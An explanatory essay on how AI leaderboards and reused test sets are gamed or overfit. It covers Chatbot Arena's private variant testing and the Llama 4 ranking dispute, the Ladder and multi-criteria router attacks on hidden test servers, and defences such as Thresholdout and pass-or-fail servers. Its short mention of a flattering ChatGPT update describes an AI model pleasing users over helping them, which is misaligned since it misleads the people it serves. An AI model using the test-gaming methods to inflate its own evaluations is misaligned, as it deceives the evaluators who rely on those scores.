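Chatbot Arena opened in 2023 as a research project, was later renamed LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both as bad, and learns the models' names only after voting (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Visitors keep submitting new prompts, so models have no fixed list of questions to memorise.

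### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins is a poor measure by itself, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a strength π, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The published rating is a logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

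Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A's strength is then 1.5 times B's and 2.25 times C's, so A should beat C 69% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly. On the published scale, A leads B by 70 points and C by 141. If voters do compare A with C and A wins only 62 of 100 votes, no strengths fit all three results exactly. The Arena then uses the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

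Small leads mean little to a user. A model 10 points ahead of another wins 51.4% of votes, and a model 100 points ahead wins 64%. The top models are also close in score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) noted that the first-placed model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few carefully chosen votes can change which model ranks first.

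Chance typically moves a rating by about 11 points after 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and by about 6 points after 3,000. Each variant gets its own visitors and prompts, so the errors in two variants' ratings are closer to independent than they would be if both variants answered the same questions.

### Twenty-seven variants before Llama 4

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined public Arena records with votes they collected from the site. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete in the ranking. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta that were tested between January and March 2025. Meta tested all 27 in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. It had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Each company saw its private results and could leave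 the scores of rejected variants unpublished.

Singh and colleagues could not see how the 27 variants had scored, so they submitted models of their own. They entered one small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

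The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way, so two copies would typically differ by 15. A company that always published the higher-scoring of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 38-point gap between the larger models. Equally popular models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one of them.

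Singh and colleagues also simulated larger searches, but their paper reports the result inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, and another gives about 100 points from testing 10. Either way, the gain is not all luck, because the simulated variants also differed in true quality.

If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes, the top-scoring variant should lead the average by about 42 points, of which about 38 reflect a higher true rating. If all 27 are equally good, the top scorer should still lead by about 13 points, entirely because it was selected as the highest of 27 noisy scores.

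A fairly accurate score can still mislead people about the companies. Suppose the 27 variants average 1200, and a rival whose variants average 1220 submits only one. The first company's top-scoring variant would score about 1242 and rank higher. A user would be right to choose it, because its true rating is about 1238, but an investor would be wrong to conclude from the ranking that the first company builds better models in general.

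### What companies learn from the voters

Private testing also gives companies data. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt visitors send, so it collects more prompts if it enters more variants or if the Arena shows its models more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Past prompts help companies prepare because some recur word for word, as 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 did in January 2025.

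To estimate how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7%, and the 70% version won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

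Under the rating formula, raising the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent is worth about 200 points, many times what luck could add. The gain reflects real adaptation to the kinds of prompts Arena visitors write and the kinds of answers the judge prefers. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the Arena data did not add general knowledge, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test and cannot measure whether the answers became more useful to people who write such prompts.

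### The ranked model and the released model

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2025), Meta reported that "an experimental chat version" of one of the new models, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the Arena. That version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta released a different version for download.

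Meta had called the ranked version experimental, but the Arena's operators wrote, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the ranking. The downloadable version was in 32nd place on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025), which cautioned that the differences between models were often marginal.

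The released model was reasonably good. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Luck in choosing among 27 variants is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. It would add about 13 points to the rating, whereas the top 20 places alone spanned about 56 points when Hays and colleagues looked. The experimental and released versions were different models, and voters preferred the experimental one, which Meta had tuned to please them. Fresh votes would probably have confirmed its high rating. Only a rule requiring the ranked model to be the released one could have prevented the confusion.

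### The operators' reply

In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

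The operators also argued that luck in private tests hardly matters, because visitors keep voting on new prompts. They calculated that 50 tests and 3,000 votes would inflate a rating by about 11 points, and that this inflation would shrink to zero as votes accumulated. Any larger gain, they argued, had to come from a better model. They thought a good benchmark should help companies find their best model before release.

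They also disputed several figures. The simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. The margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so their scores were consistent with each other. The training experiment had used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes.

The 11-point estimate is plausible. The formula for the best of 50 equal variants gives about 14 points at 3,000 votes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, projected about 10 points for the best of 27 variants at 3,464 votes, the median number of votes a model has when it enters the ranking.

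How fast this inflation disappears depends on whether the operators keep the private votes. If 3,000 private votes stay in the average, an error of 11 points falls to 6.6 points after 2,000 public votes and to 1 point after 30,000. If the operators discard the private votes, the inflation disappears at once, and Hays and colleagues point out that companies then cannot benefit from luck in private testing.

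The training experiment is weaker evidence about human voters than its large effect suggests. ArenaHard rankings normally agree closely with Arena rankings, but they may not for models trained specifically on Arena data. The dispute over how much data open models receive is mostly about definitions. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' estimates of 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones add up to 38.6%, which is close to the operators' figure.

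The reply did not resolve the problem of selective publication. In an earlier response, the operators had stressed that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison objected that this missed the main point. He argued that the Arena encourages companies to game the system if they can test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the one they release. This practice also hides how good a company's models usually are.

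### New rules and a proposed remedy

In May 2025, LMArena began marking a model's score as provisional if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The score stayed provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, under which any model with private tests keeps a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes. LMArena also tightened its filter for repeated prompts in July 2025, and the filter was removing about 10% of votes.

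Neither rule requires the operators to discard the private votes, though they can exclude older votes from a model's score. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 they recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast since the start of that month.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Llama 4 problem. If a model enters the ranking before its full release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public will get an identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until a new evaluation.

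Companies can still test as many variants as they like under the policy, see the results in private and withdraw the variants they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service now brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. If the companies Arena ranks are among the customers, it could lose business by setting strict limits.

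Hays and colleagues studied a related trick, in which a company openly enters several copies of one model. They treated the Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026 as the true ratings, added copies and simulated new votes. Some models with many close rivals gained seven or more places from a single extra copy, because a few points gained by chance moved them past several others. Gains were larger on leaderboards with fewer votes per pair of models.

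One proposed remedy is to make each company rank its own models. No model can then score higher than one its company ranked above it. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, for example, scored 1069 and 1052. Under this rule, Cohere's best score would have been 1069 if it had ranked the higher-scoring copy first, and 1052 if it had ranked the other first. Cohere could not have known which copy would score higher, so its best score would have averaged 1060.5, no better than if it had entered one copy.

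The remedy has a weakness when models really differ. An unlucky score for a company's first choice also lowers the scores of the models ranked below it, so the company might submit a false ranking to protect a model that could win a smaller leaderboard, such as the one for open-weight models.

### The same contest inside a company

Suppose the ten teams compared each of their fifty worthless variants with the current release in an internal preference test, using 1,000 votes per variant. The most successful variant should still win about 53.6% of its votes, and the best of each team's five should win about 51.8% on average. If the teams present only their winners, managers won't see the results for the other forty.

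The company can avoid this by recording every variant and giving each winner a second round of votes, then scoring it on those votes alone. It could also borrow an idea from Hays and colleagues and ask each team to name its favourite before voting starts. A team that cannot tell which of its variants is best would then gain nothing from entering five.

If a winner keeps its lead in the second round, voters prefer it, but that doesn't show it has improved. Test users also liked the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. To tell whether a variant has improved or has only adapted to voters' taste, the company needs a measure it didn't use in training or selection, such as whether users finished their task.

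The Arena has moved some way in this direction. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models partly on what happens in real work sessions, including retries, signs of disapproval and file downloads. These measures have faults too. According to Arena, the "steerability" score at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the calculation in September.

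Preference votes also reflect more than the quality of an answer. In May 2026, the operators began correcting for two biases in votes from conversations that had started with a single model. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. A company that tests variants partway through users' conversations may see a similar advantage for variants that resemble the current release.

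Replacing the voters with an AI judge can make selection inflation worse. Messing projected that entering 27 variants would gain a developer 41 points with one judge model and one wording of its instructions, compared with 10 points with human votes. More comparisons do not remove the quirks of a single judge, but averaging over three judges and five wordings cut the projected gain to 7 points. The 41-point projection applies if a developer can benefit from the choice of judge as well as from lucky votes, which could happen in a company where each team sets up its own grader.

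Comparisons between months are risky too, because voters' standards change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of decisive votes had no trend in 2024. A team that compares this month's approval rate with last year's could therefore mistake stricter users for a worse product. It is safer to have the same voters compare the new version with a fixed older one.

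The company can also accidentally repeat the Llama 4 problem with its internal tests if it ships all ten winning changes together and no voter has judged that combination.

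## Test servers that limit what developers learn

Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep supplying new prompts, but most companies have to reuse a limited set of test questions. They can keep those questions useful for longer by storing them on a server and restricting what it reports back. The restriction is needed because every score reveals a little about the hidden answers, even if developers never see the questions.

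*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that collects this information. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers. About half will score above 50% by luck. The developer keeps those sets and answers each question by their majority vote. Each set is right slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final set should score about 57%, or about 71% if the developer starts with 1,000 random sets. Picking the luckiest set would give about 54% or 55%. On any other questions, the method would still be right only half the time.

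Product teams don't submit random answers, but they do keep the changes that scored well and combine them in one release.

### How large a reused test has to be

The error formulas in the discussion of ImageNet also determine how many questions a company needs to keep the scores of all k versions within a fixed distance of their true values. If developers choose the versions in advance, the number of questions has to grow only with log k, so going from 100 versions to 10,000 at most doubles it. If each version can depend on earlier scores and the server reports those scores exactly, the number has to grow in proportion to k because of attacks like the one above, so the same increase in versions requires a hundred times as many questions.

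Adding random noise to the reported scores can reduce this growth to √k, so 10,000 versions need ten times as many questions as 100 versions do. Allouah and Duchi cite a 2015 proof that no method can do better in the worst case. Equivalently, the number of times a company can use a held-out set grows roughly as the square of the set's size (Hardt, 2015, *The reusable holdout*).

Adding noise to a test server's replies helps prevent overfitting in the same way that differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal records, hides individual records. With enough noise, swapping one test question for another would hardly change the probability of any reply. The replies then reveal little about particular questions, so developers can't tune a system to the quirks of those questions.

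### Thresholdout

Thresholdout puts this idea into practice. It comes from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The developer has full access to a training set, and the server keeps the held-out set. The procedure works as follows:

1. Someone chooses a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget of corrections.
2. For each submission, the server calculates the score on both sets.
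3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, to which the server adds a little noise, the server returns the training score.
4. If they differ by more, the server returns the held-out score with some noise added and deducts one correction from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the server stops answering.

A developer who gets the training score back learns only that the held-out score was close to it. The server can therefore answer a very large number of queries, as long as few of them overfit.

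Dwork and colleagues tested this on simulated data. They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst selected 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, built a classifier from them, and measured its accuracy on the same held-out set at over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In another simulation, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier when using Thresholdout.

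The formal guarantee is much less practical. The main theorem requires about 180 million held-out examples to keep 32 scores within 1 point of the truth with a 0.001 chance of failure, even with a budget of one correction. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the parameters in their proof for direct use and chose looser ones for the simulations.

If a product team used its shared test suite as the training set, with a threshold of 4 points, the server would usually return the suite's own score even if 2 points of it were luck. Many of the gains that teams argue about are no larger than that. *How to double dip into your holdout set*, a post on the engineering blog of the property website Zillow, recommends Thresholdout but warns that the threshold is tricky to set. If it is too low, the server reveals too much about the held-out set, and if it is too high, the held-out set hardly matters.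 The post, which reports a simulation rather than a deployment, also says that several separate held-out sets work better if a team can get them.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own defence relies on the fact that a leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. The server needs no training score and follows a simple rule:

1. It stores the best score so far and a margin, such as 1 point.
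2. It scores each new submission on the hidden test.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than the margin, the server rounds it to a multiple of the margin, reports it and stores it.
4. Otherwise, the server reports the old best score again.

Suppose the stored score is 80% and a submission must beat it by at least 1 point to change it. A submission that scores 80.7% gets the reply "80%", and one that scores 81.4% gets "81%". With this margin, the reported score can rise only about 100 times, however many versions developers submit. Developers therefore learn little from most submissions, which limits how closely they can fit later versions to the hidden answers.

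The largest error grows at most as the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. This is much better than with exact scores when k is large, but the guarantee is still loose. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the proof gives 95% confidence only that the error is below about 16 points. Halving this limit takes about eight times as many questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced this to between five and six times by adding randomness.

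The Ladder performed much better in experiments than the proof guarantees. Blum and Hardt ran their attack on a simulated competition with 4,000 hidden labels. When the server reported nearly exact scores, as Kaggle did, the attack strongly inflated the final score. With the Ladder, the error was no larger than chance would produce in the best of the same number of random submissions.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder changed the order of only a few of the top ten, and the differences were within the noise. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already sound, but not that it can improve a ranking.

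The Ladder doesn't remove ordinary selection inflation. Blum and Hardt's practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between two submissions. In the example of ten teams with fifty worthless variants, that margin is 1 point, and if the variants' errors are independent, at least one variant will almost certainly beat the current release by more than that. Blum and Hardt proved that no leaderboard can fully avoid this kind of error, even when developers choose all the versions in advance.

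### Testing releases with a pass or a fail

A company deciding whether to ship a change may need to know only whether the new model passes a test, not its score. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a server that returns only "pass" or "fail". One team supplies the test set and sets the condition for passing, for example that the new model must be at least 2 points more accurate than the old one. Developers then submit models without seeing the test questions.

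The server treats each measurement as a range. If it measures a gain of 2.5 points with a possible error of 1 point, the true gain could be as small as 1.5. When the required gain falls within the range, a company can set the server to reject the model to avoid false passes, or to accept it if the company is more worried about rejecting good models.

How many labelled questions does this take? The error bound for short messages came from a result called Hoeffding's bound. Solving it for n gives

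n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

As before, ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it, but M is now the number of different models the server might have to score. If ε is 1 point, 2ε² is 0.0002. If δ is 0.001, a single test then needs ln(2,000) / 0.0002, or about 38,000 labels.

If developers choose 32 models in advance, M is 32. M is much larger if they see each result before building the next model. Each result is a pass or a fail, so 32 results can form 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different sequences, and each sequence could lead to a different model. The bound has to cover all of these possible models, even though developers will build only 32.

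| Use of the test set | M | ln(2M/δ) | Labels to measure one model | Labels to compare two models | Labels to compare two models that differ on at most 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 7.60 | 38,000 | 152,000 | 17,000 |
| 32 tests fixed in advance | 32 | 11.07 | 55,000 | 221,000 | 24,000 |
| 32 tests with pass-or-fail feedback | 2³² | 29.78 | 149,000 | 596,000 | 63,000 |

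Renggli and colleagues give slightly lower figures for measuring one model because they guard against error in only one direction. Their figures are 51,868 and 145,443 labels for the two kinds of 32 tests.

Feedback therefore less than triples the number of labels needed for 32 tests, even though it multiplies the number of possible models by more than 100 million, because the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of M. Each additional test with feedback adds about 3,500 labels, so the total grows in proportion to k. This is eventually worse than growth in proportion to √k, but a few dozen tests need far fewer labels this way than under the guarantee for Thresholdout. A fresh set for each of the 32 tests would take about 1.8 million labels in total.

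### From 600,000 labels to a few thousand

The simplest way to measure the difference between two models to within one point is to measure each model to within half a point, which takes four times as many test examples as measuring one model to within a point. Renggli and colleagues reduce this number by using the fact that successive versions of a product usually give mostly the same answers.

When both models give the same answer, that question contributes nothing to the difference in accuracy. If at most 10% of answers differ, the average difference fluctuates much less than Hoeffding's bound allows for. Bennett's inequality, a bound that takes this smaller variation into account, gives

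n = ln(4M/δ) / (p × h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u

and p is the largest permitted share of changed answers. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the denominator is about 0.00048. For 32 tests with feedback, the numerator is 30.5, so the result is about 63,000 questions instead of 596,000. The server first checks that the models differ on few enough answers, which takes no labels.

It also needs fewer labels, because people label only the questions on which the two models disagree. With a stricter failure chance of 0.0001, one comparison needs about 21,900 questions, but only 2,188 of them need labels, which takes about three hours at five seconds a label. These numbers cover each submission separately. To cover 32 submissions with feedback at once, the same formula gives about 67,700 questions and up to 6,800 new labels per submission.

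The server counts how often developers have used the test set and signals that a new one is needed when they reach the planned number of tests. Developers can then use the old questions for tuning. The size of the test set determines this number, so nobody has to guess when to replace the set.

A company can also replace the test set as soon as a model passes. Every earlier reply on the current set must then have been "fail", so only one sequence of replies is possible at each step. M falls from 2³² to 32, and measuring one model takes 55,000 labels instead of 149,000. This works well if passing is rare, for instance when a model must gain 10 points to pass. A company that ships small improvements every day would need a new test set every day.

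Alternatively, the server can accept every submission and send the results only to someone outside the development team. That also keeps the requirement low, but developers no longer learn whether their changes helped.

Renggli and colleagues tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. By Hoeffding's bound, comparing the models to within 2 points, without feedback to developers, required 44,268 labels. Because successive models differed on no more than 10% of their answers, 5,509 labels were enough. Under all three conditions they tried, the server kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth. The eighth did better than the seventh on the developers' own data but worse on the hidden test.

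The savings are harder to get with language models that write free text. Two versions rarely produce identical answers, so someone has to grade both to find out whether they differ in correctness. Good test tasks for coding agents are also expensive to write. On a suite of 1,000 questions where 10% of results change, Bennett's inequality guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, accuracy only to within 4.3 points for one test and 8.8 points for 32 tests with feedback. Typical errors would be much smaller, about 1 point for one comparison, but the company couldn't rule out the larger ones with that much confidence.

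All these guarantees also assume that the hidden questions are a fair sample of real use. If they aren't, the server's results will be very reliable for those questions but may not hold for real use. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their server can't detect when real requests have changed.

### A gauge for a worn-out test set

A related system, ease.ml/meter, is for teams that want to keep reading their failed tests (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019, *Quantitative Overfitting Management*). Developers can inspect a validation set freely, while the server keeps a separate test set encrypted. The server compares each new model's scores on the two sets and returns one of, say, five signals showing the size of the gap. The lowest might mean a gap of 0 to 5 points, and the next a gap of 5 to 10.

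Suppose a model scores 90% on the validation set and 82% on the hidden set. The developer learns only that the gap is between 5 and 10 points, and can decide to collect new validation questions. The server also guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that scores on the hidden set are still accurate to within a limit such as 1 point. When it can no longer guarantee this, it signals that the hidden set needs replacing too.

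A gauge with five possible signals can produce many more sequences of results across ten models than a pass-or-fail test can. For an error of 1 point and a 0.01 chance of failure, the gauge needs 108,000 hidden labels. Hubis and colleagues reduce this to 66,000 by reporting only the largest gap so far, which can rise but never fall. A fresh test set for every model would take 380,000 labels in total.

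A high signal doesn't identify the cause, because older or easier validation questions also produce a gap. Scoring an earlier model on both sets would show whether the gap was already there.

The system also needs fewer hidden labels when two developers make five models each than when one makes ten, provided that neither learns the other's results. In one setting, the requirement fell from 100,000 to 71,000. The same argument applies to pass-or-fail tests. The bound for measuring accuracy within 1 point, with a failure chance of 0.001, is about 211,000 labels for one team making fifty submissions and about 67,000 for ten isolated teams making five each.

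Teams that change the same product rarely work in isolation. When one team's change passes, it becomes part of the release that the other teams build on, so their next submissions depend on the result. If a company adds up its teams' test budgets as if they worked separately, its test set will become unreliable sooner than it expects.

### When many versions can be the best

The Ladder works because few submissions set a new record. Allouah and Duchi showed in September 2026 that this may not hold when a leaderboard reports several criteria. One of their examples compares three systems on two tasks, say, coding and writing. System A fails 10% of coding tasks and 90% of writing tasks, B fails 40% of both, and C fails 90% of coding tasks and 10% of writing tasks. If the tasks count equally, C doesn't beat B. But C is best for someone who only needs writing, so a leaderboard that serves this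 person has to report C's result as well. With more criteria, many more submissions can be best for somebody, and reporting each one's result reveals more about the hidden test.

Their theorem concerns a leaderboard that lets users weight the criteria as they like and reports only the best score under the chosen weights. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of test questions needed still grows with log k. As criteria are added, it grows exponentially with their number, until there are some constant multiple of log k criteria. From that point, it grows with √k, just as when the server has to report every score. The natural logarithm of a million is only about 14, so a fairly modest number of criteria might be enough to lose the Ladder's advantage. But the theorem doesn't give the constant, so a company can't use it to work out how many criteria are safe. The problem remains even if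 the leaderboard announces only the winner's name under each set of weights.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks that each had five to ten criteria. They used recorded answers, so they didn't have to run any models. For each benchmark, they took two models with complementary strengths and built thousands of routers, which are programs that send each question to one of the two models at random. They submitted the routers, kept those that received favourable feedback, and combined them by majority vote into a final router. Then they scored it on questions that the attack had not used.

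Researchers compared two kinds of leaderboard. The single-score leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score. The multi-criteria leaderboard showed a router's results on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

| Average over four benchmarks | Single score | Several criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reported and held-out scores (90th percentile) | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
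| Final router came first on the reused test but not on held-out questions | 49% | 95% |

The final router did not come first on the held-out questions in any trial. The rate of false winners varied widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On HELM Lite, a single score produced false winners in 0.8% of trials, while several criteria produced them in 99.2%. On LiveBench, the rates were 76% with a single score and 88% with several criteria, so a single score gave little protection.

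The single-score leaderboard in this comparison revealed every new record, whereas the Ladder reveals only those that beat the previous best by a set margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 points on a third benchmark, HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell from 56% to 8% with a single score and from 93% to 67% with several criteria. A larger margin gives more protection but hides more real improvements. They also designed a multi-criteria Ladder, which adds noise and releases a result only if it clearly improves on the best so far under some weighting of the criteria. They are still looking for simpler mechanisms that would work with realistic amounts of data.

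Allouah and Duchi's attack shows that a weakness exists, but they leave open how often it affects ordinary development. Three of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, and real product changes aren't random routers. In the experiment that gave AI agents one bit of feedback per attempt, honest search produced little overfitting, but that feedback concerned a single score. A company that reports separate results for coding, mathematics, chat and safety gives its developers more information. To test whether this causes harm, Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons influenced later versions and checking whether those gains persist on new questions.

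### Approving updates to medical software

Makers of medical AI have a similar problem, but their data is much more expensive because labelling a test case can require a specialist. A manufacturer may want to update an approved algorithm many times, and the usual approach is to test each update on a new dataset. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) studies how to reuse the same test data safely.

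Feng, Gossmann and colleagues treat each possible update as a separate hypothesis in a tree of approvals and rejections, like the sequences of passes and fails in ease.ml/ci. They aim to limit the chance of approving even one unacceptable update anywhere in the tree. A tree for five updates contains 31 possible submissions. Sharing a 5% error chance equally among them leaves about 0.16% for each, which makes good updates hard to approve. Their method instead builds on statistical procedures in which a successful test passes its share of the permitted error on to later tests, giving good updates a better chance of approval without a larger dataset.

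A strict test of each update can still allow a slow decline. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this problem under the name "bio-creep". If each update may be up to 1 point worse than the last, ten approved updates could lose 10 points in total. The same can happen when ten product teams each show that their change does no significant harm. Comparing every update with a fixed older version, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the accumulated loss.

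Old test data also become less useful when the patient population changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) therefore considers a system in which the manufacturer locks each proposed update and the approval procedure re-evaluates all of them whenever new patient data arrive. This avoids relying on an ageing test set, but only if someone keeps labelling new cases.

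### From research to practice

The US Food and Drug Administration has taken part in such research. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes a collaboration between one of the agency's science offices and the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers designed two procedures for continually adjusting a medical model while guaranteeing that it is not meaningfully worse than the original. Both did better than the unchanged model in simulations and in a study that predicted patients' risk of chronic lung disease. The collaboration is evidence of the agency's interest, but it doesn't mean the agency requires or accepts these procedures for approving products.

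The best evidence of commercial use concerns ease.ml/ci. Renggli and colleagues based its conditions on two years of work with users, including university scientists and technology companies with live products. One of the most popular conditions combined a small gain in accuracy with a limit on how many answers could change. Renggli and colleagues don't name the companies or report whether the server prevented bad releases. They found that even experienced engineers at large technology companies could be "clueless" about how to build a test set for a given level of reliability.

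In 2015, Hardt suggested that companies apply these methods to the internal benchmarks they use before deployment. A practitioner quoted in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) still found best practices for automatic testing "less defined" in machine learning than in other software. The study recommends recording a model's performance after every change to the code, which makes it easier to find the change that caused a problem. But if the scores come from the hidden test set, developers who can read them learn the details that a pass-or-fail server withholds.

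## ARC Prize and how long a secret test set lasts

Most benchmark owners keep their questions secret, report ordinary scores, and write a new test when the old one is no longer useful. This is simpler than running a server like the Ladder. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs puzzle contests for AI systems, has released two new versions of its test since 2024, so its records give some idea of how long a secret test set lasts.

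The AI researcher François Chollet published the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help. People find the puzzles easy, and two testers scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks.

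### Who can run which tasks

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in early 2025, has the same kind of puzzles but harder ones, in sets with different levels of secrecy.

| Set | Who runs it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, as often as they like | Research and practice |
| Semi-private (120 tasks) | ARC Prize for commercial models, the contest's server for entries | Published model scores, and the scores competitors see during a contest |
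| Private (120 tasks) | The contest's server and a few trusted parties | Final contest ranking |

ARC Prize has a semi-private set because testing commercial models means sending the tasks to their makers' servers. In its testing policy, ARC Prize requires the companies not to keep the data but accepts that some tasks may leak over time. Contest entries are less likely to leak tasks because they run without internet access.

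Under its policy, ARC Prize bases each published score on a single run and warns AI companies not to use the tests as a development tool, but the policy doesn't limit the total number of runs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve scores on the semi-private test set for one model, at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two setups.

### Ten thousand scores on a hundred tasks

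ARC-AGI-1 had weaker protection. Several contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and competitors saw their scores on them while still improving their entries. In their technical report on the 2024 contest, the organisers estimated that competitors had received about 10,000 such scores, and worried that each one could reveal something about the hidden tasks. The true number may be higher, since the 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries (ARC Prize, 2024), though an entry that crashes produces no score.

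Suppose a team adds a routine that only completes symmetrical patterns, and its score on the hundred hidden tasks rises from 40 to 42. The team has not seen the tasks, but it now has reason to think that about two involve symmetry, and it can write more routines of that kind. After thousands of scores, a collection of routines may fit those hundred tasks much better than it would fit a hundred new ones.

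Luck also inflates the top score. If a system can solve half of all such puzzles, chance typically moves its score on 100 of them by 5 points. The best of 10,000 equally good entries would gain about 19 points from luck if their errors were independent. The real figure must be much lower, because entries that use similar methods fail on the same tasks. But the top score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, and the scores alone can't show how much of that rise would have carried over to new puzzles.

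### Two scores for the same system

With ARC-AGI-2, competitors could tune their entries to the semi-private tasks, but the private tasks decided the final ranking. Three teams in the 2025 contest have both an earlier score and a final one. The earlier scores come from an undated ARC Prize leaderboard that does not name its test set, so the comparison assumes that it used the semi-private tasks and that each team's system changed little before the final ranking. The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, as reported by Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

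| System | Score on the more exposed tasks | Score on the more secret tasks | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
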